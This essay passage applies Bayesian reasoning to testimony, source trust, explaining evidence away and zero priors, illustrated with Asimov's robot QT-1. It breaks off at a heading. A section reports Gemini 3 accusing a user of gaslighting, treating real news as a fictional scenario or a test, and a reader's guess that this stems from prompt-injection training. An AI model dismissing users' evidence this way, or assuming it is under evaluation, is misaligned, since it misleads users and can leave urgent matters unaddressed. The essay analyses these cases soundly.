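A much better witness is often hard to find, but several ordinary ones may be enough. Each independent witness who reports the white ball multiplies the odds by 9, so *n* of them give odds of 9<sup>*n*</sup> to 999. The probability is 0.9 per cent with one witness, 7.5 per cent with two, 42 per cent with three and 87 per cent with four.

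The mathematician Charles Babbage used this result against Hume in 1838. In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, he accepted the maxim but argued that testimony could satisfy it. He estimated the odds against a man's rising from the dead at 200 billion to 1, based on the number of people who had died and stayed dead. He then imagined six witnesses, strangers to one another, who are each right 99 times in 100. The chance of all six being wrong is 1 in 100<sup>6</sup>, or one in a trillion, which is five times smaller than the chance of the miracle. Bayes' rule leads to a similar conclusion if we treat the resurrection like the white ball. Six likelihood ratios of 99 multiply to about 940 billion, which makes the odds nearly 5 to 1 in favour and the probability about 82 per cent. With five witnesses, the probability would be less than 5 per cent.

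Babbage thought that enough witnesses could establish any miracle if each was more likely to speak truly than falsely. Earman shows that each witness need only be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not, by a margin that does not shrink towards zero as witnesses are added. Suppose witnesses say "white" 80 per cent of the time when the ball is white and 60 per cent of the time when it is black. They are wrong about most black balls, but each report of "white" has a likelihood ratio of 4/3, and 25 such reports in agreement would make the white ball more probable than not.

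Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when they could have disagreed in many ways. In another of Laplace's examples, two witnesses, one right nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers. If they haven't colluded, the chance that they are right is 2,079 in 2,080. If the urn held only two numbers, it would be 21 in 22. The chance is higher with 100 numbers because two witnesses who are wrong independently will rarely name the same one of the 99 wrong numbers.

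Reports that are each plausible can also be very unlikely to all be true. One person says that he saw a man dead two weeks ago, and another says that she saw him alive yesterday. Laplace models this with two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone moves a ball from one urn to the other, then draws a ball from the second urn. Two witnesses, each right nine times in ten, see one draw each, and both report white. Either report alone would justify 90 per cent confidence. But both can be true only if the same white ball was drawn twice, the second time from among a million black ones. The probability that both witnesses are right is about 1 in 222,000. One of them is almost certainly wrong, but nothing indicates which, so confidence in each report falls to 50 per cent.

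### Witnesses who share a source

These gains depend on the reports being independent. If four people report a white ball because one of them looked and told the others, the four reports have the same likelihood ratio as one. The probability that the ball is white is then 0.9 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for four independent witnesses. Similarly, if a language model's prompt contains ten web pages that copy one press release, they provide only as much evidence as one report.

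An agent rarely knows for certain that its witnesses are independent, and even a small doubt greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all four witnesses are repeating one person's report and a 90 per cent chance that each looked separately. If the ball is white, the chance that all four say so is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.68. If it is black, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.01. The likelihood ratio is about 67, compared with 6,561 for witnesses who are certainly independent, and the probability that the ball is white is 6 per cent.

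More witnesses would lower the probability further, to 2 per cent if twenty people all reported a white ball. Twenty independent witnesses who each err one time in ten would all be right only about one time in eight, so perfect agreement among twenty people is a sign that they share a source.

Earman uses the same reasoning about people who say that aliens abducted them. He would not believe them even if there were hundreds of millions, but pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. Many of them draw similar pictures of their captors, which he takes as evidence that television and the press influenced them. He adds that we could in principle find independent witnesses to such an event. This is a better answer than giving alien visits a prior so low that no number of witnesses could matter, because it identifies a specific defect that better evidence could remove.

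A report can also reach an agent through a chain of people. If ten people pass along a yes-or-no answer and each gets it right nine times in ten, the final answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.24. In 1699, the mathematician John Craig used a similar idea to date the Second Coming, assuming that Christ would return before the evidence for the Gospels faded. Earman notes that Hume rejected this kind of argument because most links in the chain were printers and copyists, who reproduce a text faithfully.

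### How an improbable report lowers trust in its source

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how reliable its witnesses are. Usually it has to judge the source and the claim together, and a report is evidence about both. For example, Price observed that we immediately believe a report that number 1,500 came first in a lottery, but hesitate over a report that number 1 did, though both are equally improbable. Number 1 is striking, so we have a reason to suspect that someone is trying to surprise us.

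Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave a simple model of such judgements in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is either reliable, in which case it reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case what it says has nothing to do with the truth. Let *h* be the prior of the claim, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that an unreliable source would make this claim anyway. The report can come from a reliable source if the claim is true, which has probability *hr*, or from an unreliable one, which has probability *a*(1 − *r*). It follows that

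$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{hr}{hr + a(1-r)}$$

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,[\,r + a(1-r)\,]}{hr + a(1-r)}$$

A report multiplies the odds that its source is reliable by *h*/*a*, where *h* is the probability the agent gave the claim beforehand and *a* is the probability that an unreliable source would make it. Trust in the source therefore rises if *h* is greater than *a* and falls if it is smaller. Number 1 and number 1,500 have the same *h*, but an unreliable source is more likely to say "number 1", so only that report lowers trust.

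Laplace's witness to the white ball fits the model if he has an 80 per cent chance of being reliable and a 20 per cent chance of guessing "white" or "black" with equal probability, since he is then right 90 per cent of the time. When he reports a white ball, the probability that the ball is white rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and the probability that he is reliable falls from 80 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If he reports another white ball from a fresh draw, the agent should barely change its belief about that ball's colour, because the likelihood ratio of his report is now about 1.02 instead of 9.

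People seem to make both adjustments without being told to. Collins, Hahn, von Gerber and Olsson (2018) found in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that an unexpected claim lowered people's trust in its source, and that people's trust in a source affected how much its claims changed their beliefs.

Lower trust also protects an agent from extravagant promises. Blaise Pascal argued that if witnesses promise infinitely many happy lives to those who obey, it is worth obeying however improbable the promise is. Laplace compares these witnesses to someone who announces that the highest number has been drawn from an urn, and who would gain by saying so. If the witness lies one time in ten, and half of his lies name the highest of *N* numbers, the probability that he is telling the truth is less than 1/(1 + *N*/20). A promise of *N* happy lives is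 then worth fewer than 20 on average, however large *N* is, whereas an agent that kept its trust constant would do whatever the most extravagant speaker asked.

### When the prior is wrong

The same adjustment can trap an agent whose prior is wrong. Suppose that an honest witness tells it three true things about separate matters, each of which the agent considers only 10 per cent likely. The agent gives the witness an 80 per cent chance of being reliable at first, and thinks that an unreliable witness would make each claim half the time. Bovens and Hartmann's model gives these results:

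| | Trust in the witness | Probability of each claim reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 80% | (10%) |
| After one true report | 44% | 50% |
| After two | 14% | 22% |
| After three | 3% | 13% |

The teacher's second surprising report makes the agent doubt the first, and after the third its belief is almost back where it started. The agent has updated correctly throughout, yet it has lost nearly all its trust in an honest teacher. Groups can become divided in a similar way. In Erik Olsson's computer model Laputa, simulated agents revise their opinions and their trust in one another at the same time, and two camps can move further apart as each comes to distrust the sources that contradict it.

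One solution is to judge a source by whether its claims prove true, as well as by how plausible they seem. If the agent can check a claim and finds it true, the claim's prior no longer matters, and the odds that the source is reliable go up by a factor of 1/*a*. Suppose the witness whose reliability fell to 0.8 per cent now predicts a dial reading to three digits, which an unreliable witness would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing. If the prediction is correct, his reliability rises to 89 per cent. In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to compare updating on outcomes with updating on expectations, and found that misjudging the quality of evidence does harm and that under some conditions no strategy helps. However, the claims an agent most needs help with are often those it cannot check. A source may also be reliable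 about dials but not about the origin of robots, so the agent has to decide how far success in one subject counts in another.

Independent sources can also persuade the agent. In the model, each new source with its own chance of being reliable has a likelihood ratio above 1, even if the agent distrusts every earlier one, so enough of them will overcome any prior above zero. But the agent must be willing to consult them and must not assume in advance that they are all colluding.

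Price would have told the agent to be less sure of its prior. He imagines telling an ordinary man of his day that people can bottle lightning and discharge it through their friends. The man would think him mad or a liar, but someone who thought properly would remember how little of nature he had observed and would expect to hear strange things that were true. This is sound advice, and it suits a week-old robot, but it gives limited help in judging any particular story. An agent may be nearly certain that the world contains things it has never imagined and still give each description of them a tiny probability, because false descriptions far outnumber true ones.

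Joint updating is therefore not defective just because the agent began with a wrong prior. An agent that updates this way can reasonably reject a true report, as the Indian prince did. It would be at fault if it then stopped checking the claims it could check, or treated every new source as discredited.

### Powell and Donovan as witnesses

QT-1 has known the two witnesses to its construction for only a week. Suppose it gives the story a prior of 1 in 1,000, as before, and gives Powell an even chance of being reliable. The probability it should give the story after hearing his report then depends mostly on how likely Powell would be to tell this particular story if he were unreliable.

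Powell could have given countless false accounts of where a robot came from. If an unreliable Powell would have chosen this one only one time in 1,000, his report resembles the announcement of ticket 79, and QT-1 should raise the account's probability to 50 per cent and trust him as much as before. But Powell also resembles Laplace's witness with a stake in the number, because a man who wants a robot to work for him gains by claiming to have made it. If an unreliable Powell would tell this story one time in ten, QT-1 should give it a probability of about 1 per cent, and its trust in him should fall from 50 per cent to the same level. A reasonable robot could defend either estimate of how often an unreliable Powell would tell the story, so the evidence allows QT-1's first refusal to believe him.

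Donovan's word is not independent of Powell's, so his agreement adds much less than that of an independent witness of the same quality. Such a witness would raise the probability from 1 per cent to 11 per cent on the more suspicious estimate, and from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent on the more trusting one.

QT-1 could make the two men's accounts more independent by questioning them separately and asking each which of a hundred parts they fitted first. If they built the robot and remember doing so, they will name the same part. If they invented the story and did not rehearse this detail, they have about a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing. A match would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 100, and would raise even the suspicious robot's credence in their story from 1 per cent to just over 50 per cent. A match on a second, unrelated detail would raise it to 99 per cent.

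## How an agent explains contrary evidence away

QT-1 could ask Powell and Donovan separately which part of the robot they fitted first. Matching answers would suggest that the men hadn't made the story up. But their answers would match just as reliably if the Master had given both men the same false memory of building the robot, so no number of matching answers would favour the engineers' story over this explanation.

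### Why better evidence of telepathy can be better evidence of deception

The physicist E. T. Jaynes examined a real case of this kind in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). In an experiment that two researchers reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart made 37,100 guesses at the identity of cards, each with a one in five chance of being right. Luck alone should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, plus or minus 77. The report credited her with 9,410. That score is about 10<sup>136</sup> times more probable if she could guess right 25 per cent of the time than if she was only lucky.

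Jaynes put his own prior odds on telepathy at 10<sup>−10</sup>, or one to ten billion. If telepathy and luck had been the only possibilities, the report should have made him almost certain of telepathy. It did not convince him at all, because he could think of other ways the report might have come about. Mrs Stewart could have used a small mirror that nobody noticed. The researchers could have made mistakes in their records, left out her bad days or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the innocent mistakes. Each would produce a high score about as easily as telepathy, and he already thought each more probable than telepathy before he saw the report.

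Suppose an agent gives a claim a prior of 10<sup>−12</sup> and deception a prior of 10<sup>−4</sup>, and both predict the evidence equally well. The table shows what happens as the evidence gets stronger. Strength is how many times more probable the evidence is under either hypothesis than if neither is true.

| Strength of the evidence | Probability of deception | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
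| 1 (no evidence) | 0.01% | 1 in a trillion |
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 50% | 1 in 200 million |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 99.99% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10<sup>136</sup> | 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million |

The evidence rules out luck, but the claim remains 100 million times less probable than deception, as it was at the start. Jaynes writes that sensational reports have "the opposite effect" to the one intended. That slightly overstates his result, since the claim does become 10,000 times more probable than it was. Its probability then stops rising, and more evidence of the same kind can only make the agent surer of deception.

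Evidence makes the claim more probable relative to deception only if it is less probable under deception than under the claim. In this example it would have to be 100 million times less probable under deception for the two to become equally likely. Four independent safeguards would be enough if a deceiver could get past each of them only one time in 100, and a fifth would raise the claim's probability to about 99 per cent. But a safeguard works only against the methods it can detect. If one deception in 10,000 is carried out by somebody who controls the laboratory and can defeat any safeguard, that possibility has a prior probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and is still 10,000 times more probable than the claim after every test.

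Jaynes once had the same difficulty in getting people to believe him. He and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, had developed a new method for analysing signals, and they reported that it improved resolution by "orders of magnitude". People found it easier to suppose that the two men were charlatans. Jaynes thought that researchers would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50 per cent improvement. He and Bretthorst overcame the disbelief by giving away their programs. Doubters could then try the method on their own data, instead of relying on examples that a charlatan might have chosen to make a worthless program look good.

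An agent that reasons as Jaynes did will sometimes be wrong. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, and changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study. In Mrs Stewart's case, Jaynes notes that later investigations added to the evidence of deception. He concludes that people who reason perfectly well may still disbelieve someone who is telling the truth.

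### Which belief should take the blame

The hypothesis that someone is lying is an example of an auxiliary hypothesis, a side assumption that lets an agent keep its main belief when the evidence seems to go against it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict what an astronomer will see, we need a theory of how planets move and assumptions about how telescopes work and which planets exist. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs, including mathematics and logic. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem–Quine thesis.

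*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses two planets to illustrate how contrary evidence can be explained away. The orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out that the pull of an unseen planet would account for this, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's predictions, so Le Verrier tried the same explanation and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

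Bayes' rule gives a way of dividing the blame. Call the main belief *h*, and let *a* be the assumption that conflicts with the evidence *d* when combined with *h*. For Uranus, *h* is Newton's theory and *a* is the assumption that no unknown planet is disturbing the orbit. If the evidence rules out *h* and *a* together, and fits every other combination equally well, then

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)P(h)} \times P(h)$$

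Gershman takes this formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. It becomes simpler in terms of odds. Let *s* be 1 − P(*a* | *h*), which is how probable the agent would have considered an unseen planet before the trouble with Uranus, assuming that Newton was right. Then

$$\frac{P(h \mid d)}{P(\neg h \mid d)} = s \times \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)}$$

An auxiliary hypothesis therefore protects a belief only to the extent that it was already probable. Suppose that an agent is 90 per cent sure of Newton's theory, and considers an unseen planet equally likely whether or not the theory is true:

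| Unseen planet, before | Newton's theory, after | Unseen planet, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 91% |
| 10% | 47% | 53% |
| 1% | 8% | 9% |

The agent is right to keep the theory and look for the planet in the first row, but it should give up the theory in the last. An agent that began 99.9 per cent sure of Newton, however, could reasonably keep the theory even in the last row, since its confidence would fall only to 91 per cent. The evidence that made the agent so confident justifies this, though it looks like stubbornness from the outside. Gershman adds that inventing an explanation after the event is not a fault in itself, because the explanation's value depends only on its prior probability and how well it predicts the evidence.

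Explaining evidence away lowers the odds on the main belief further when each new piece of evidence needs its own excuse. Three unrelated excuses, each with a probability of 10 per cent, divide those odds by 1,000. Gershman's example is Holocaust denial. Deniers have to explain why the Jewish population of Europe fell by six million. If they say the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration statistics don't show it, and if they say somebody falsified the statistics, they need a reason for that too.

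A main belief can lose less probability when one excuse covers all the contrary evidence than when each piece needs its own. A person who decides that all newspapers lie makes one assumption and can then dismiss any number of articles. But the formula assumes that the excuse predicts the evidence with certainty, and a sweeping excuse usually doesn't. If it gives the evidence a probability of only *q*, and the rival beliefs still predict it fully, the odds on the main belief are multiplied by *s* × *q* instead of *s*. Le Verrier and Adams supposed a particular planet whose pull matched the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Someone who said only that something was disturbing Uranus could have said the same about almost any orbit, and should have got much less credit.

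People do invent excuses of this kind. When a teacher dropped two blocks of different weights and they hit the ground together, some middle-school pupils decided the heavier one had landed first by too little to notice. Others decided the blocks weighed the same, although the teacher had told them otherwise. Gershman thinks such responses can be rational for someone who expects events to have a few reliable causes, because that person will look for a hidden cause before attributing a surprise to chance.

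An experiment by Dorfman, Bhui, Hughes and Gershman (2018) supports part of this account. Players chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. In one version, a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, while in the other, a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Rocks were more informative about the mine in the tycoon's version, because he never put them there, and players learned more from them in that version than in the bandit's.

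This does not prove that people who explain evidence away are usually being rational. Gershman accepts that wishful thinking could produce many of the same results, and that nobody has yet systematically measured the relevant priors and likelihoods. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that people do not approximate Bayes' rule, but revise their beliefs in ways that maintain a "psychological immune system". Bayes' rule is more useful as a standard than as a description of how people reason. By that standard, an agent can use an excuse to keep a belief only if it considered the excuse reasonably probable before the contrary evidence appeared.

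### How the same evidence can drive two agents apart

In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Afterwards, both groups were more confident in their original views. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this response can be rational, though many psychologists had taken it as plain evidence of irrationality.

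They imagine two readers, Alice and Bob. Alice is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that most experts agree with her. Bob thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it deters crime, but an 80 per cent chance that most experts believe it does. So each thinks that most experts probably disagree with them. Both also believe that if the experts are right, a study reaches the correct result 90 per cent of the time, but if the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to reach either result.

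On this theory, if the experts are right, the chance that the first study will find no deterrence and the second will find it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, which both readers take as support for their own side. By Bayes' rule, Alice goes from 80 to 88 per cent and Bob from 20 to 12. Neither has made a mistake, although they have read the same two studies and agree about how studies turn out.

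Such a split is possible only if something besides the disputed question affects the evidence. If the results depended on deterrence alone, Alice and Bob would have to agree on which view each study supported, and both would move toward that view. If the experts' opinion also affects the results, they can reasonably interpret the same result differently. Jern and colleagues also generated 20,000 random sets of probabilities for each of several situations with such a third factor. The two simulated agents moved apart in roughly 5 to 12 per cent of the sets, so the split does not depend on carefully chosen numbers.

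To see whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 417 participants a medical puzzle. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Two test results then pointed to diseases in different classes. In one condition, one of these diseases was common and the other rare, so participants should have dismissed the result for the rare one as false and become surer of the class that already seemed more likely. When participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent did become surer, compared with 22 per cent in a control condition where the tests named only the classes. Without that question, the most common response, given by 40 per cent, was to become less sure. Jern and colleagues call this qualified support, which seems fair because the priors affected how people responded, but many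 did not respond as Bayes' rule requires.

This argument can justify only so much stubbornness. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions an agent's present opinion must equal its best estimate of what its opinion will rationally be later. Alice can check this before she reads anything. Two studies that both found deterrence would take her to 96 per cent, two that both found none would take her to 54, and a conflict in either order would take her to 88. She puts the chances of these outcomes at about 30, 30 and 40 per cent. Weighted by those chances, her future opinions average 80 per cent, which is where she started, although she may end up more confident. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational. On those assumptions, though, an agent that can tell in advance that anything it reads will strengthen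 its belief is not following Bayes' rule.

### QT-1 watches a robot being built

In Asimov's story, Powell and Donovan try to settle the argument by assembling a robot while QT-1 watches. QT-1 answers that they have only put together parts that the Master made. Powell then appeals to the books in the station's library. QT-1 has read them all and finds them ingenious, but says that the Master created the books for the men, who cannot reason their way to the truth and need some story about where they came from.

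The first answer has some merit. The men did not make the parts, and a demonstration of assembly is equally probable whether the parts came from Earth or from the Master. When Donovan protests that they came from Earth, he is again offering testimony. But Powell originally claimed that he and Donovan had put QT-1 together, and QT-1 has now watched them assemble another robot. It has given up much of what it was disputing, but it is still just as sure of its creed.

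Suppose that before the demonstration QT-1 considers its creed ten times as probable as the engineers' story. Suppose too that, if the creed were true, there would be only a 20 per cent chance that these inferior beings could assemble a working robot, and a 10 per cent chance that the Master would stock a library with false books for their comfort. Both facts are almost certain if the engineers' story is true. The odds on the creed should then fall from 10:1 to 2:1 after the demonstration, and to 1:5 after the books. QT-1 could defend higher percentages, especially for the books, since a Master who looks after simple minds might well supply them with simple stories. Its mistake is to act as if having an excuse cancelled the evidence completely.

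QT-1's excuse about the books can also be used to explain away any other evidence. When the men leave for Earth, QT-1 believes that they are going to their dissolution and that it is kinder to let them think otherwise. It would give the same reply to a letter or a visitor from Earth. The engineers would have done better to first ask QT-1 to predict whether two humans could assemble a working robot and what the Master would have put in the library. QT-1 would then have had to decide how probable these things were under its creed before it knew which answers would protect that creed.

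Gershman similarly recommends working on the auxiliary hypotheses around a person's central belief one at a time, because attacking the belief directly tends to fail. Educational researchers advise teachers to give pupils the necessary background and a plausible alternative theory, and to support a surprising result with several lines of evidence. Powell began by telling QT-1 that he and Donovan had built it, then told it about stars and billions of people. He presented his best evidence, assembling a robot in front of QT-1, only after it had a theory of its own to defend.

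### The language model that rejected the date

Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. The model would not accept his word that it was 2025, according to *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, BusinessGhana's reprint of a TechCrunch report. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it was not connected to the internet at first.

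Karpathy showed Gemini 3 articles and images from 2025, but it called them fabricated and accused him of trickery and gaslighting. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model dismissed his repeated attempts to prove the date. When he switched on its web search tool, the model accepted the date, apologised, and said it was "suffering from a massive case of temporal shock".

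The model's first error was probably in its prior. People use a language model after its training has ended, often for a year or more, so it should not have assigned a low probability to a date later than any in its training data. QT-1 had no comparable reason to expect that Earth existed. But given the model's low prior for 2025, the rest of the conversation follows the pattern Jaynes described.

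Suppose the model thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 2025, a 10 per cent chance that it is 2024 and the user is trying to trick it, and an 89 per cent chance that it is 2024 and there is no trick. Articles dated 2025 rule out the last possibility but fit the other two equally well, because a user trying to trick the model could forge them. The probability that it is 2025 therefore rises only to about 9 per cent. Further articles add almost nothing, because the user could have forged those too.

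The search tool made the evidence less probable if Karpathy was lying, because he could choose what to paste into the conversation but could not easily choose what a search engine would return. If a trickster could arrange for a search to return pages from 2025 only one time in 1,000, the results have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for the true date over a trick. The odds in favour of the true date rise from 1:10 to 100:1, a probability of about 99 per cent. The search might even have found the same articles that Karpathy had already supplied. Either way, they reached the model as text in its prompt, but Karpathy could have written them only if he had supplied them himself.

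This reconstruction fits what happened, though nobody measured the model's probabilities. Gemini 3 may simply have learned in training to accept search results and doubt users, without weighing how either could be wrong. Someone could distinguish the two explanations by feeding the model forged search results and giving it good reason to suspect them. The model would become more cautious if it weighs its sources, but would accept the results as before if it has only learned to defer to the tool. The distinction matters in practice because whoever runs the tool can alter what it returns.

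Other users described similar behaviour, but their reports are anecdotes and give little indication of how common it is. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions people who had tried to convince language models of facts such as who held political office. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the writer of a nonfiction newsletter about AI asked Gemini 3 to edit a piece on recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning stated that it had to treat the text as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. The post's author thought the model was too ready to suspect that it was being tested.

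Readers of another post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, reported seeing similar reasoning. One wondered whether it was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the prompt to take control of a model, often by making it believe something strange about its situation. This guess is worth investigating because training a model to suspect such text would also raise its prior for deception in honest conversations.

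A model can dismiss evidence as fiction or a test even more easily than as a forgery. A forged article has to look real, but a story or a test can contain anything, so no text in the prompt can rule out either one. The assumption may be harmless when the model is only improving a newsletter's style. But it would do harm if the writer asked whether the events in the newsletter called for urgent action, because a model that took them for fiction would have no reason to say yes.

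## Beliefs that no evidence can move

An agent that explains evidence away can still change its mind, as long as it gives the claim it is resisting a probability above zero. If Gemini 3 had put the chance that it was 2025 at one in a billion, strong enough evidence could still have persuaded it, but no evidence could have if it had put the chance at exactly zero.

### Why zero stays at zero

Because Bayes' rule works by multiplication, a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence:

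$$P(H \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid H) \times P(H)}{P(e)} = \frac{P(e \mid H) \times 0}{P(e)} = 0$$

This holds for any evidence *e* to which the agent gave a probability above zero beforehand. If it gave *e* a probability of zero too, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. Certainty is just as permanent as a prior of zero, because an agent certain of a claim gives its negation a probability of zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this using log odds. On this scale, zero and one lie infinitely far from every other probability, and each piece of evidence moves the agent only a finite distance.

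The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a probability of zero or one to anything that logic alone does not settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (quoted in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*). In Lindley's example, which the blog post *Cromwell's Rule* (2009) repeats, a person who gives a probability of zero to the Moon's being made of green cheese would not change their mind even if whole armies of astronauts came back carrying green cheese.

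The main objection to Cromwell's rule is that nobody can follow it when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose a pointer can stop anywhere on a dial, and every exact point is equally likely. If each point had a probability of one in a million, any million and one of them would have a total probability above 1. The same problem arises for any other positive number, so each point must have a probability of zero, yet the pointer will stop at one of them. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, discusses several proposals for telling such events apart from impossible ones and gives a counterexample to all of them. Another suggestion is to use infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. That would technically satisfy the rule, but it would not help an agent learn, because an infinitesimal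 multiplied by any ordinary likelihood ratio is still infinitesimal.

This objection does little harm to the rule in practice, because instruments report readings to a limited number of digits, and every such reading can have a positive probability. A newer objection is more troubling for real agents. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, argues that only an ideally rational agent that knew all of logic could give every coherent hypothesis a positive probability. Any other agent will not have thought of most hypotheses, and will be unable to tell whether some of the others contain a hidden contradiction. It can set aside a few per cent of its probability for "something I have not thought of", but that phrase predicts nothing, so evidence cannot favour it until someone supplies an actual hypothesis. The rule is still good advice about hypotheses that an agent has considered, and QT-1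 had considered the engineers' story.

### QT-1's axiom

QT-1 holds as an axiom that no being can make another superior to itself, and treats this like a truth of logic, for which Lindley would permit certainty. But the idea of a being that makes something superior to itself is not contradictory, so whether such beings exist is a question for observation. Arbital adds that some people would apply Cromwell's rule to logic too, which seems wise for any agent that can make mistakes in proofs.

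The axiom rules out the engineers' story only if QT-1 is also certain that it is superior to the men. If the men built it, then either the axiom is false or QT-1 is not their superior, so the probability of their story can be no greater than the sum of the probabilities of those two possibilities. If QT-1 is certain of both premises, that sum is zero. If it is only 99.9 per cent sure of each, the story can have a probability of up to 0.2 per cent, which is twice QT-1's prior in the earlier examples. A very small doubt about the premises would therefore have been enough to make the men's evidence count again.

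Without that concession, the evidence pushes QT-1 towards stranger and stranger beliefs. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the idea that the Master forges evidence, down to the last detail, to comfort humans. The men then take QT-1 to a factory on Earth and show it the blueprints for its own brain. Every other version of its creed makes this experience almost impossible. The probabilities still have to add up to 1, and the engineers' story stays at zero, so the one-in-a-billion idea becomes nearly certain. QT-1 would have followed Bayes' rule perfectly and ended up further from the truth.

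An observer can look for this fault by asking the agent what evidence would convince it that the rejected claim is more likely than not. An agent with a prior of zero cannot honestly name any, but an agent with a very small prior may not be able to either.

### A prior too small for any experience

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an agent of the latter kind in the essay *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013). A shabby stranger asks for five dollars. He says that our world is a computer simulation, that he comes from outside it, and that in return he will use his powers to save a googolplex (10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup>) of lives.

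If a stranger promises to save a googolplex of lives in return for five dollars, an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability ought to pay, even if the stranger is almost certainly lying. Pascal's promise of infinitely many happy lives raises the same problem. A prior based on description length does not solve it, because a very short program can specify a googolplex. One solution is a "leverage penalty", which reduces the prior in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect. The probability that five dollars will save a googolplex of lives is then about one in a googolplex, so the agent need not pay.

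The stranger now opens a hole in the sky, edged with blue fire. The agent agrees that he has extraordinary powers but remains certain that he will not save a googolplex of people. A few days later, a colleague shows it some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The agent rejects these too, because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, and therefore that people alive today could affect that many. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

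The agent's refusal follows from a limit on how strong any evidence can be. Suppose that its evidence *e* is a particular string of *n* bits from its senses. If the claim *H* is true, the probability of that string is at most 1. If *H* is false, the agent gives some weight *w* to the possibility that its input is random, perhaps because its sensors have failed. Random input produces each string of *n* bits with a probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so the probability of *e* if *H* is false is at least *w* × 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. It follows that

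$$\frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \neg H)} \le \frac{1}{w \times 2^{-n}} = \frac{2^n}{w}$$

A claim can therefore reach even odds after *n* bits only if its prior odds were at least *w*/2<sup>*n*</sup>. This limit is generous for ordinary purposes, since twenty bits are enough to overcome odds of a million to one. If a person's eyes deliver a million bits a second, a century of sight provides about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, which allows a likelihood ratio of at most about 10 to the power of 950 trillion. A *w* of one in a million adds only six to that exponent. But overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would require an exponent of a googol, and collecting enough bits at the same rate would take about 10<sup>87</sup> years.

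The limit exists only because *w* is greater than zero. If an agent were certain its senses could not fail, it might believe anything after a single bit, but it would be breaking Cromwell's rule by giving such a failure a probability of zero. An agent that admits it might be malfunctioning must accept that no evidence will convince it of some claims, even though it gives them a positive prior.

In practice the limit is much lower, because every other available explanation of a hole in the sky is better than random input. Suppose the agent thinks it has a one in a billion chance of having a vivid hallucination, and that one such hallucination in a thousand would look like this. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 10<sup>12</sup>. As with Jaynes's deceivers, the best rival explanation limits how much the evidence can change the agent's belief.

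### Repairs to the Muggle

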